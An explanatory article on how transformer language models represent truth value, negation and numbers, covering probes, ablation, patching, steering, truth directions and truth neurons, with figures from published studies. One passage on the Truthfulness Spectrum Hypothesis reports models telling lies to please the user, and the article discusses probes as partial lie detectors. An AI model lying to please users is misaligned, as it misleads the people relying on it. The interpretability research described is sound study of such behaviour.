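# Boolean and numerical neurons in transformers: how models represent truth, negation and quantity, and whether the representations are shared

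## Neurons, directions and the ways of testing them

A transformer language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, turns text into long lists of numbers and uses them to compute a probability for every possible next piece of text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those inner numbers represent. A "Boolean neuron" is a unit whose activity follows a yes/no property of the text, such as whether a statement is true, and a "numerical neuron" is one whose activity follows a quantity, such as the value of a written number. These are descriptive labels, and researchers mostly speak of truth directions, truth neurons, negation neurons and number representations. Whether separately trained models end up with the same representations is an open question, and the answer depends in large part on how one defines "neuron", "true" and "the same".

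### One token on its way through a block

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each. The vector has a few hundred entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer takes a linear projection of the current vector, computes something from it, and adds the result to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum of the token's original vector and every layer's output so far the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer subtracts it.

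The layers are grouped into blocks, each with attention heads followed by a feed-forward layer (also called the MLP or FFN). In the text "Paris is in Italy", an attention head at the token "Italy" computes a weight for that token and each one before it, forms a weighted sum of vectors computed from those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream at "Italy". Information about Paris can reach the vector for "Italy" only through attention. The feed-forward layer handles each position separately, so it can respond to the mismatch between city and country only if an attention head has already moved information about the city to "Italy". After the last block, the unembedding matrix turns the vector into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and a normalising step turns the scores into probabilities.

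The neurons sit inside the feed-forward layer. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write that layer as

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Here x is the residual stream vector after rescaling, the matrices W and vectors b are learned in training, and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry separately. In GPT-2, σ is GELU, which returns values close to zero for strongly negative inputs and leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged.

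Neuron j has one row r_j of W_in, one entry b_j of b_in and one column c_j of W_out. Its activation is a single number per token, a_j = σ(r_j · x + b_j), which is large when x points in the direction of r_j. The neuron adds a_j · c_j to the residual stream, and the layer's output is the sum of all its neurons' contributions plus b_out. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes the version used in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, where the activation is the product of two projections of x, σ(g_j) · u_j, with only the first passed through σ. The activation of such a neuron depends on two directions, and because u_j can be negative, the neuron can either add or subtract a multiple of c_j.

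Multiplying c_j by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. For neuron 11065 in layer 18 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Ahmad and colleagues found "true" and several spellings of "yes" at the top of the resulting ranking and spellings of "false" at the bottom. Because this method uses only the weights, it shows the neuron's direct effect on the output but not which texts activate it.

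### Directions, and neurons that respond to several things

A model can represent a property without giving it a neuron of its own. For example, a layer might have two neurons, A and B. A true statement raises both by one, while a formal tone raises A by one and lowers B by one. Neither neuron alone tracks truth, because tone also changes both. A formal falsehood raises A just as an informal truth does. But the sum A + B tracks truth, and the difference A − B tracks tone. The sum corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and projecting the activation vector onto that direction measures how strongly the property is present.

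In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain why single neurons are still worth studying. If we rotated every vector in the residual stream, and rotated the matrices that read and write those vectors to match, the model would behave identically. Each coordinate would then hold a different quantity, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. In the feed-forward layer, σ acts on each entry separately, so a similar rotation would generally change the model's behaviour. The neurons therefore form what the paper calls a privileged basis. This makes it reasonable to ask what a single neuron responds to, though the answer may not be simple.

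A neuron often responds to unrelated things. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives two possible reasons. The directions that represent properties may not line up with individual neurons, as with A and B, or the layer may represent more properties than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* tested a very small network that had to store five properties in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was rare, it stored more than two, in directions that were not all at right angles, so one active property looked like faint activity in others.

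The researchers who built that toy model call it very unclear how far the result carries over to real networks. Some evidence suggests that it does. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports that many early-layer neurons in language models respond to large collections of unrelated word sequences, while some properties of the wider context, such as whether the text is Python code, seem to have dedicated neurons in the middle layers. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an earlier count by Geva and colleagues, who found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. So a neuron that separates true from false statements on a curated list may be doing something else on most other text.

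### What "yes/no" and "number" can refer to

A study of yes/no information may examine any of three things that can easily vary independently: the truth value of a statement, its polarity (whether it is affirmative or negated), or the answer word "Yes" or "No" itself.

| Statement | Truth value | Polarity | Answer to "Is this right?" | Answer to "Is this wrong?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | true | affirmative | Yes | No |
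| Paris is in Italy. | false | affirmative | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Italy. | true | negated | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in France. | false | negated | No | Yes |

An experiment that uses only the first two rows and the question "Is this right?" cannot separate truth value from answer word, because the two always agree. Adding the negated rows separates truth from polarity, and the last column separates truth from the word "Yes". The answer word also matters in itself, because once a model has produced it, it becomes part of the text the model continues from. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) investigates cases in which a model's earlier Yes or No influences its later answers.

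"Number" is at least as ambiguous. "Shelf 12 holds pears, plums and figs" involves three kinds of number: the value of the written numeral 12, an unstated count of three fruits, and word position, since "figs" is the seventh word. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 whose activation varies with a token's position in the text, whatever the token is. They also found a neuron that lowers the probability of integers between 1700 and 2050 as the next token, which in effect suppresses years. Neurons that respond to or affect any of these quantities are numerical in some sense, but finding one kind is not evidence that another exists.

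### Probing, ablation, patching and steering

Ahmad and colleagues used prompts that can illustrate all four methods. Each prompt gives the model a statement and asks whether it is True or False. The prompts come in pairs that differ only in the asserted fact, as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy" do. The researchers read the model's scores for "True" and "False" at the last position, just before the model answers.

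To train a probe, a researcher records the activations at that position for several hundred statements and fits a simple classifier to tell true from false. A linear classifier finds a direction u and a threshold. A simpler way to find a direction is to subtract the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The researcher then measures how well u separates true from false statements that were not used in training. A common measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is chance. A high score shows that the property can be read from the activations, but not that the model itself uses it. Another problem with this prompt is that a probe for "true" at the last position may only be detecting that the model is about to produce the word "True".

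To ablate a neuron, researchers set its activation to zero or to its average and check how the model's verdict changes. For a direction u, they replace only the activation vector's projection onto u, so h becomes h − (h · u − m)u, where m is zero or an average. If the verdicts collapse, the component mattered for these prompts, though perhaps only because ablating it damaged the model generally. Ablating random directions is a good control for this. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) describes a test with that control in models trained on artificial languages that require a running count. The test sent the altered activations straight to the output layer, so it did not show how later layers would have processed the change.

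A component may be active even if ablating it changes nothing. Experimenters have often seen other components make up for a deleted one, which they call self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this is an illusion. Some neurons always oppose the verdict, in proportion to the signal they receive from the main neuron. Deleting that signal also removes their opposition, which looks like compensation. Of the 81 downstream components they examined in four models, 68 responded linearly to the size of the signal, 52 by opposing the verdict and 16 by supporting it. The evidence is decent but narrow, since it covers one True/False task at one position, and the linear relationship holds only within the range of activations that occur naturally.

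Zero is an odd value to choose when the aim is to remove a neuron's signal. Suppose a neuron has activation 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one (invented figures), so that the neutral value is 2. Setting the neuron to zero moves it twice as far from neutral towards "false" as the false statement does, rather than removing the signal for "true".

Activation patching avoids that problem by using a value from a real run. Researchers run the model on both statements of a pair, copy an activation from one run into the other, and check whether the verdict changes with it. Ahmad and colleagues did this with neuron 11065. For each statement, they measured how far the score of the correct verdict exceeded that of the wrong one, then added the two differences for each pair. The total averaged 7.78, but fell to 3.67 when they swapped the neuron's activations between the two statements, so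 this one neuron accounted for 52.7% of it. This is much stronger evidence than a good probe provides, but it doesn't show whether the neuron represents truth or the answer word, and the tokens it promotes make the answer word a serious candidate.

Patching can also show at which layers a state affects the output. *Written Once, Read Differently* copied the state at the answer token from a conversation with "Yes" into one with "No", one layer at a time. At the start of the network, this transferred the answer's full effect on the next answer. Copying at later layers transferred less and less of the effect, because information about the answer had already reached later token positions.

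Patching results depend on the experimenter's choices. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) lists the pair of prompts, the size of the piece copied and the measure of behaviour. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, raise the deeper worry that patching may put the model in a state it never reaches on its own. In their simplest example, the natural states fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of a state at the far right edge with the vertical coordinate of one at the top edge gives a point at distance r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. They measured such departures for three common kinds of intervention. Many are harmless because the difference has no effect on later layers. Others can activate pathways that are normally inactive, and the output may then appear to confirm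 the hypothesis.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, so h becomes h + αu. If adding the truth direction to "Paris is in Italy" changes the verdict from False to True, then the direction is sufficient to change the answer in this context. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that ablation suggests necessity on a given distribution of texts, while steering suggests sufficiency in a given context, and that both can push activations outside their natural range. A large α increases this risk. An easy further check for a truth direction is to steer again under the question "Is this wrong?". A direction for truth should now produce "No", while a direction for the word "Yes" will still produce "Yes".

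### Two pitfalls in picking out neurons

Researchers also use probes to list important neurons. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) found two mistakes in how this is commonly done. They worked mainly with M-BERT, a multilingual model that fills in words rather than continuing a text, and with grammatical attributes such as tense, gender and number (singular or plural). Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of the model's word vectors. Ferrando and colleagues would call these units, because they reserve "neuron" for values straight after the nonlinearity, but the methodological lesson still applies.

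The usual procedure ranks units with a probe and then judges the ranking by how well the same probe does on the top few, which confuses the quality of the probe with the quality of the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov separated the two by testing each of two classifiers with rankings from three methods, the same rankings reversed, and a random ranking. In a little under half of the 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, the original rankings beat random ones and random ones beat reversed ones, whichever classifier each was paired with. In the rest, one classifier with a random or even a reversed ranking could beat the other with its top-ranked units. This was partly because the classifier that was usually more accurate was also better at memorising arbitrary labels for individual words, which made its accuracy weaker evidence of what the units encode.

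The other mistake is to assume that the model uses whatever a probe can find. To check, they changed the top-ranked units and watched which word the model predicted. In layer 2, they could usually zero about 400 of the 768 units without changing the output. They then tried shifting the units from their average for one grammatical value towards their average for the other. With 50 units for Spanish gender in layer 2, zeroing produced errors in 1% of predictions and shifting in 49%. Shifting had the intended effect, changing the word's gender but keeping the word, in 37% of predictions. The ranking that worked best here compared averages without using a probe, and it had been mediocre in the probing comparison. The information encoded and the information used overlapped but were not the same. Researchers who find a high probe score for a claimed truth neuron or number neuron should therefore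 test it with an intervention, and if zeroing has no effect, they should try a different intervention before ruling the neuron out.

### Four senses of "shared"

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four things that a claim of universality could mean, and treat each as a matter of degree. Functional universality means that models give the same output for the same input, as when two models both judge "Paris is in Italy" to be false. Algorithmic universality means that they follow the same steps, for instance by first retrieving the country that Paris is in and then comparing it with the one stated. Representational universality requires only that the activations of both models contain the same information, such as the statement's truth value. Implementation universality means that a particular neuron or attention head in one model does the same specialised job as a particular one in the other.

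Models that share a representation in one sense may not share it in the others. Two models can give the same answers by different procedures, and Gurnee and colleagues cite work on small networks that found several algorithms for a single task. Two models can also both represent truth as a direction but have no neurons in common, because each may spread that direction over its neurons differently. Even when neurons do correspond, their numbering is arbitrary, so a researcher has to search all of the other model's neurons for the match to neuron 11065.

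The verdict experiments show why the distinction matters. In Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, Ahmad and colleagues also found two neurons per model that carried between 53.9% and 56.6% of the effect. Four model families thus share a behaviour, and in each of them one or two neurons account for a large part of it. This suggests that the models may share components. But Ahmad and colleagues did not compare the neurons' activations across models on ordinary text, and neurons that do the same job on one prompt may differ on all others.

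What differs between the models also matters. The smallest change is the random seed, which fixes a model's starting weights before training. Gurnee and colleagues varied only the seed to get a rough upper limit on the similarity to expect under larger changes, and found close counterparts for only 1–5% of neurons. Qwen and Llama differ in training data, architecture and tuning as well as seed, so when a match between them fails, it is hard to know which difference caused the failure.

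## Truth value as a direction in the residual stream

Most research on how language models represent truth looks for a direction rather than a neuron. Researchers usually take short, uncontroversial statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", label each one true or false, and train a probe on the residual stream at the statement's last token.

### Computing the direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, find the truth direction θ by subtracting the class averages, μ⁻ for false statements from μ⁺ for true ones, and call this mass-mean probing:

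θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The probe's output for a new activation x is p(x) = σ(θ · x), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Marks and Tegmark first subtract the overall average from the activations, so the boundary between "true" and "false" is at θ · x = 0.

The main alternative is logistic regression, which finds the direction whose predicted labels best fit the real ones. The two methods can give different directions. In an invented example, activations have two coordinates. Truth shifts a statement one unit to the right, and falsehood shifts it one unit to the left. Length also shifts it, by (2, 2) for long statements and (−2, −2) for short ones.

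| Statement | Activation | Score on (2, 0) | Score on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, long | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| true, short | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| false, long | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| false, short | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so θ is (2, 0), which is exactly the direction from false to true. But θ classifies the statements badly, because the long falsehood scores higher than the short truth. Logistic regression would find (1, −1), which cancels out length and classifies all four statements correctly, but lies 45 degrees away from the direction of truth.

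The mean difference is better for steering. Adding (2, 0) to the activation of the long falsehood gives (3, 2), the activation of the long truth, while adding (1, −1) gives (2, 1), which doesn't match the activation of any statement.

When the new statements are of the same kind as the training ones, Marks and Tegmark correct the classifier and leave θ alone:

p(x) = σ(θᵀ Σ⁻¹ x)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their class average, so it measures how much they vary for reasons other than truth. If we add random scatter with a variance of 1 to each coordinate in the example, Σ has 5 on its diagonal and 4 elsewhere. Σ⁻¹θ then points along (5, −4), close to the direction logistic regression found. The two directions are the same when data is unlimited and both classes have equal covariance.

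A third method, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels. Burns and colleagues designed it to take pairs of statements with opposite truth values and find a direction along which their probabilities of being true add up to one.

### The 2023 experiments on LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark first used activation patching to find where in the model to look. Their prompt contained two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto" makes the statement true. They copied activations from the true version into the false one, one layer and one token position at a time, and measured how the scores for TRUE and FALSE changed.

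In LLaMA-2-13B, copying activations had a large effect at three places: the city name, the end of the statement (its last word and the full stop), and the last position before the answer. The activations at the last position already translate directly into words like "true", so they hold the model's answer. Marks and Tegmark took their probe data from the full stop, which comes after the whole statement but before the request for a verdict. They also dropped the examples and the request, so the probes' training text did not contain the words "true" and "false".

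True and false statements separated clearly within each topic, but not always in the same direction. For "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", the 13-billion-parameter model separated true from false in opposite directions. The 70-billion-parameter model used the same direction for both, and the 7-billion-parameter model grouped the statements by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models represent narrower properties, such as how closely two words are associated, which correlate positively with truth in some datasets and negatively in others. Training a probe on both kinds of statement should cancel out such a property, and it did improve generalisation. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words.

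The causal test used the same Spanish statements. Marks and Tegmark added a truth direction to the activations at the end of each false statement, subtracted it at the end of each true one, and measured how the gap between the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE changed. A result of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or labelled true statements FALSE as confidently as it normally labels false ones.

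| Source of the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements | mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| City statements | logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities with negations | mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities with negations | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

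A direction computed from sentences about cities can reverse whether the model labels a statement about Spanish vocabulary true or false. In the 13B model, the mean difference and logistic regression classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the mean difference was far more effective for steering, as the two-dimensional example suggests. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones made the probe more accurate on Spanish words but reduced the mean difference's steering effect on false statements in the 13B model from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this result.

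### Shifting attention heads

Earlier in 2023, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make a model's own answers more truthful. They trained one probe on the output of each attention head in LLaMA-7B, using 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy on pairs held back from training. The gap between probe accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own answers was about 40 percentage points.

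The intervention ranks the heads by probe accuracy, keeps the top K, and changes the output z of each one to

z + α s θ

where θ is that head's truthful direction, s is the standard deviation of its activations along θ, and α sets the strength. The shift applies again at every token the model generates. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that its developers had tuned to follow instructions, the share of truthful answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

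A model can also score well on truthfulness by replying "I have no comment" to everything, so the benchmark's main measure multiplies truthfulness by informativeness. Li and colleagues found that stronger shifts made the model more truthful but less helpful, and they leave α for the user to set. The directions behind the doubling came from the same benchmark as the test questions, and the improvement was smaller on three other benchmarks.

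### How far a truth probe carries

A probe with thousands of weights might find a truth direction in noise. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving Llama-3.1-8B random weights and repeating the probing procedure on statements about animals. Four kinds of probe had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on held-out statements with the random weights, and all four had an AUC of 1.0 with the real weights, so the direction comes from training.

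Bao and colleagues then trained probes on simple statements and tested them on other material. The probes did better than chance on statements joined by "and" and by "or", with weaker results for "or" on three of the topics. The paper counts any AUC above 0.5 as success, which is a low standard. More impressively, the probes also worked on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. On MMLU they generally ranked right answers above wrong ones better than probes trained on MMLU itself. Making three of the five worked examples in the prompt wrong barely changed the results, so the probes seem to respond to the final answer and not to the general reliability of the text. Whether probes trained on affirmative statements worked on negated ones depended on the model. They failed in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six topics only in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

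Bao and colleagues also used a probe to filter answers. Llama-3.1-8B was right in 55.29% of the TriviaQA answers they sampled. The probe accepted 80.26% of the answers, and 64.06% of those were right, so only about a fifth of the rejected answers were correct. But the probe also accepted nearly two thirds of the wrong answers, which makes it useful for filtering but far from reliable as a lie detector.

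In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) looked for where this generalisation stops by varying the number of steps needed to check a statement. They tested two Llama and two Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The easy factual tasks involved one city, a negation, or two cities joined by "and". The harder ones required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. The arithmetic tasks were equations with one, two or three operations.

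In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, truth on the easy factual tasks was almost perfectly readable from the early to middle layers. For arithmetic and counting it became readable much later, so a study of only one layer may miss it. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-operation equations reached an average AUC of 0.96 on the easy factual tasks, even though an equation like "37 + 15 = 52" has little in common with a sentence about Paris. But a probe trained on two-operation equations scored below 0.65 on three-operation ones. On the five-city counting task, a probe scored 0.82 when trained on that task and 0.57 when trained on a two-city version. In further tests, probe performance on counting broke down at three cities.

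The probes may have scored poorly on three-operation equations because a small model cannot work them out in one pass, and so has no truth value to represent. Poulis and colleagues cannot rule this out, because they did not compare the probes with the models' own answers. This explanation fits the five-city result less well. A probe trained on the five-city task found some information about truth, but not along the direction that worked for two cities. The harder statements are also longer, which may account for part of the difference.

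### One dimension or several

Li and colleagues had already found a hint that one direction was not enough. They fitted a probe to the best attention head, then a second probe constrained to be at right angles to the first, and the second still did better than chance. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for further directions by their effect on the model's output. They define a truth cone by k unit vectors, v₁ to v_k, at right angles to each other. The cone contains every non-zero combination λ₁v₁ + … + λ_k v_k in which no λ is negative. In a genuine truth cone, every such combination should change the model's verdicts.

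They found the vectors by gradient descent, which improves a candidate step by step. The objective had three parts: adding a vector to the activations for a false statement should produce "Yes", removing it from those for a true statement should produce "No", and removing it should leave answers to ordinary instructions unchanged. They then drew 64 random combinations from each cone and measured how often the answers switched.

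The larger models passed easily, with all answers switching in Qwen2.5-7B for cones of every size from one to five dimensions, and 97.3% still switching in Gemma-2-9B at five. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate fell from 100% at two dimensions to 27.1% at five. In Qwen2.5-3B, it dropped from 98.6% at one dimension to 45.1% at two, then rose and fell again, so it does not seem to give a clear count of the dimensions of truth.

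Yu and colleagues also compared the cones with the mean-difference direction. In Gemma-2-9B, that direction had a cosine of between 0.12 and 0.23 with the first vector of the cone and about one billionth with the others. They take this as evidence that the mean difference captures only one aspect of truth. But the near-zero values almost certainly come from the search procedure, since two random directions in the model's 3,584-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of around 0.02. These values are therefore weak evidence about the model. More generally, a search for vectors that flip an answer can find ones that the model does not normally use.

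Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to the single axis for a different reason. It treats every statement that is not true as false, even though a model may have no information either way. To imitate that case, they wrote statements with made-up names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and tested 16 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Ordinary probes often confidently labelled these statements true or false, even when the procedure allowed them to give neither label.

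Their own method trains one probe for "true", one for "false" and one for "neither". It uses every token and learns which ones carry the signal, since "The city of Riga is in" has no truth value until the country appears. The directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites. Their effective rank, which would be close to 1 if they lay on a single line and 2 if they were fully independent, was 1.93.

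This does not quite show that truth itself takes up two dimensions. Suppose the horizontal axis is truth and the vertical axis is whether the names are familiar, with true statements at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1) and invented ones at (0, −1). The direction from the average of the other two classes to "true" is (1.5, 1), and the one to "false" is (−1.5, 1). Their cosine is −0.38, far from the −1 of exact opposites, even though truth varies only along the horizontal axis. Since all the "neither" statements have invented names, familiarity is a plausible candidate for the second dimension. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also want the result confirmed on more natural examples of missing knowledge.

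*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models have some truth directions that work across many domains and others that are specific to one, which could explain why probes transfer well in some cases and poorly in others. The general directions were good for detecting falsehoods, but the specific ones were better for steering. One proposed explanation is that the general direction found by a probe is a sum of specific ones, and only the specific ones affect the output. If there were four specific directions at right angles, a step of length 1 along their sum would move the activation by only half a unit along each. The paper also reports that post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant, further separates lies told to please the user from other kinds of untruth.

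### Effects of the preceding text

The truth of a statement can depend on what comes before it, so relevant context should change a statement's position along a good truth direction, while irrelevant context should not. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this with school science questions on Llama-2 and OLMo models. A typical prompt contains a question about when New York has its shortest period of daylight, a statement that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and then a claim that "December" or "June" is a correct or incorrect answer.

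Schouten and colleagues trained a logistic probe on Llama-2-7B using examples without premises. It gave answers an average probability of 0.50 on their own, 0.78 after a premise that supported the answer and 0.24 after one that contradicted it. A truth direction should respond to premises this way, but random characters in place of the premise moved the probability by about as much as the real premise had, and an unrelated premise had 90% of the effect. Training the probe on examples with premises roughly halved both errors. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports somewhat better results. Relevant context changed the representations more than random context in most cases, though the paper made that comparison only in the final layer.

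Schouten and colleagues also moved the activations of a supporting premise in Llama-2-13B towards "false", then measured the probability of the conclusion along the same direction. That probability fell, and the probability of contradicted conclusions rose. The largest change was about ten percentage points. The direction therefore seems to play some part in how the model carries information from one sentence to the next, although most of that information may be carried in other ways.

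### What else the direction could track

A direction that seems to represent truth might instead represent plausibility, since true statements are often more probable as text than false ones. Marks and Tegmark found that the correlation between truth and the log probability of the text in LLaMA-2-70B was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for statements about Spanish words, but −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although that makes the statement false. A probe that detects plausibility should therefore fail on negated statements.

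To separate truth from plausibility, one experiment used probes trained on text with no factual content, in which the last token was either the most likely continuation or the hundredth most likely. These probes worked on the Spanish statements but did worse than chance on sets where truth and probability diverge. Good truth probes do not fail on those sets, so the activations contain information about truth beyond plausibility.

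The steering result is less clear. In the 13B model, the mean-difference direction from the non-factual text had an effect of 0.70 on false Spanish statements and 0.54 on true ones, compared with 0.77 and 0.90 for the direction from city statements. This test could not separate truth from plausibility well because the two nearly coincide for the Spanish statements, but repeating it on the negated Spanish statements would separate them well.

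The direction may also represent only the word the model is about to answer with. This is unlikely for Marks and Tegmark's probes, whose training text did not ask whether statements were true, but it is a serious concern for the truth cones. Yu and colleagues allowed only the outputs "Yes" and "No", and their instructions always paired "Yes" with true statements, so a direction that represented agreement rather than truth would have passed every test. When they lifted the restriction, the steered models sometimes replied "Sí" or "Nein", so the effect is not tied to one English word, but the direction could still represent agreement. The "Is this wrong?" check would settle this, because it pairs "Yes" with false statements.

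Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested truth directions without using answer words. They cut a statement off just before its last part, shifted the activation along a truth direction, and compared the probability of the correct ending with that of a random ending of the same length. Their own direction had the largest effect in favour of the correct ending, with a standardised effect of 0.44, against 0.16 for the mean difference. This is evidence that the direction represents something other than agreement, but that could be plausibility rather than truth, because the correct ending of an affirmative sentence is usually also the plausible one.

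The direction a probe finds also depends on whether the prompt includes an instruction. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on bare statements and on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?", with "Answer:" at the end. For the easy factual tasks, the directions found with and without the instruction were nearly at right angles, and changing the final punctuation mark did not alter this. Probes trained with differently worded instructions agreed closely with one another. One likely reason for the difference between bare and instructed prompts is that the activation after "Answer:" also encodes the answer the model is about to give, as the last position did in the patching experiment on LLaMA-2. The term "truth direction" may therefore refer to different things in studies that read the activation there and studies that read it at the end of a bare statement.

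The hardest alternative to exclude is that the direction represents common belief rather than truth. "Paris is in France", for example, is both true and widely believed. Marks and Tegmark say that their simple statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed", and Bao and colleagues expect their probes to capture an overlap of the two. TruthfulQA is a better test because its false answers include many popular ones, and a probe on Li and colleagues' best attention head still reached 83.3% accuracy. But that probe was trained on the same kind of questions, so it may have learned how corrections of popular myths are usually phrased. A stricter test would apply a probe trained only on facts about cities to common misconceptions.

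## Individual neurons linked to truthful answers

A truth direction can draw on thousands of neurons, so finding such a direction does not show that any single neuron tracks truth. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, claim that some neurons do. They searched six open models for neurons that push the model towards true answers, and found between 35 and 655 in each. Setting these to zero made every model less accurate, and they conclude that many language models encode truthfulness at the level of neurons. Their totals include units inside the attention modules as well as feed-forward neurons, so "units" is a safer term than "neurons" for what they counted.

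### How the units were selected

Li and colleagues took their questions from a 790-question version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of misconceptions (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022). Each question has one true and one false answer, of similar length where possible. They labelled the two answers A and B in random order and told the model to reply with only the letter. They calculated the probability of the true answer by adding the probabilities of its letter in upper and lower case.

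The next step measures how much each unit contributes to that probability. An obvious measure is the gradient, the rate at which the probability f changes when the unit's activation n changes slightly. But an important unit can have a gradient of zero. Suppose f rises by 0.2 each time n rises by 1, up to n = 2, and then stays level (invented figures). If n is 4 on this prompt, a slight change in n has no effect, although the unit has raised the probability by 0.4. *Integrated gradients* avoids this problem, as *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, by averaging the gradient along the path from a baseline value n₀ to the actual one:

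attribution = (n − n₀) × (average of ∂f/∂n between n₀ and n)

With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 0.2 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.1, and 4 × 0.1 gives the full 0.4. Li and colleagues approximated the average with 20 steps.

For each unit and question, they computed the attribution for the letter of the true answer and subtracted the attribution for the letter of the false one. A unit that adds 0.1 to both letters, perhaps because it makes the model more likely to reply with a letter at all, has a difference of 0. One that adds 0.1 to the true letter and takes 0.1 from the false one has a difference of 0.2. A unit that always favours A has a positive difference when A is true and a negative one when B is true, so its average should be about zero because the answers are in random order.

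To narrow the list, Li and colleagues dropped every question the model got wrong, since a wrong answer may only mean that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. They kept units that scored above a set percentage of a question's highest score on at least 40% of the remaining questions. They then used a one-sided t-test to check that each unit's average difference was above zero, correcting for the large number of tests. They picked units using one half of the data and tested them on the other half.

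### Effects on TruthfulQA

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues set the selected units to zero and measured accuracy on TruthfulQA ten times, with the answers in a new random order each time. As a control, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen units.

| Model | Units | Baseline accuracy (%) | Random units zeroed (%) | Selected units zeroed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.67 | 65.91 | 58.59 |
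| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.55 | 55.47 | 49.90 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.76 | 51.42 | 49.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.15 | 62.10 | 43.31 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 181 | 58.06 | 58.46 | 50.04 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.89 | 61.85 | 49.35 |

The largest drop was in Llama-3.1-8B, where zeroing 37 units lowered accuracy by 18.84 percentage points. Accuracy fell well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the model now tended to choose the popular misconceptions. In OLMo-2-7B, zeroing 655 units lowered accuracy by only 1.38 points, or about 11 of the 790 questions. That model was already close to guessing, so it had almost no above-chance accuracy to lose. All six drops are statistically significant, but the test compares ten orderings of the same questions, so it doesn't show that the drops would recur on new questions.

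The damage was fairly even across question categories. It was smaller for questions asking which celebrity fits a description, and Li and colleagues suggest these depend more on knowledge of particular people. Most of the units were in the middle layers, with a smaller concentration in later ones. This roughly matches where other researchers have found truth directions.

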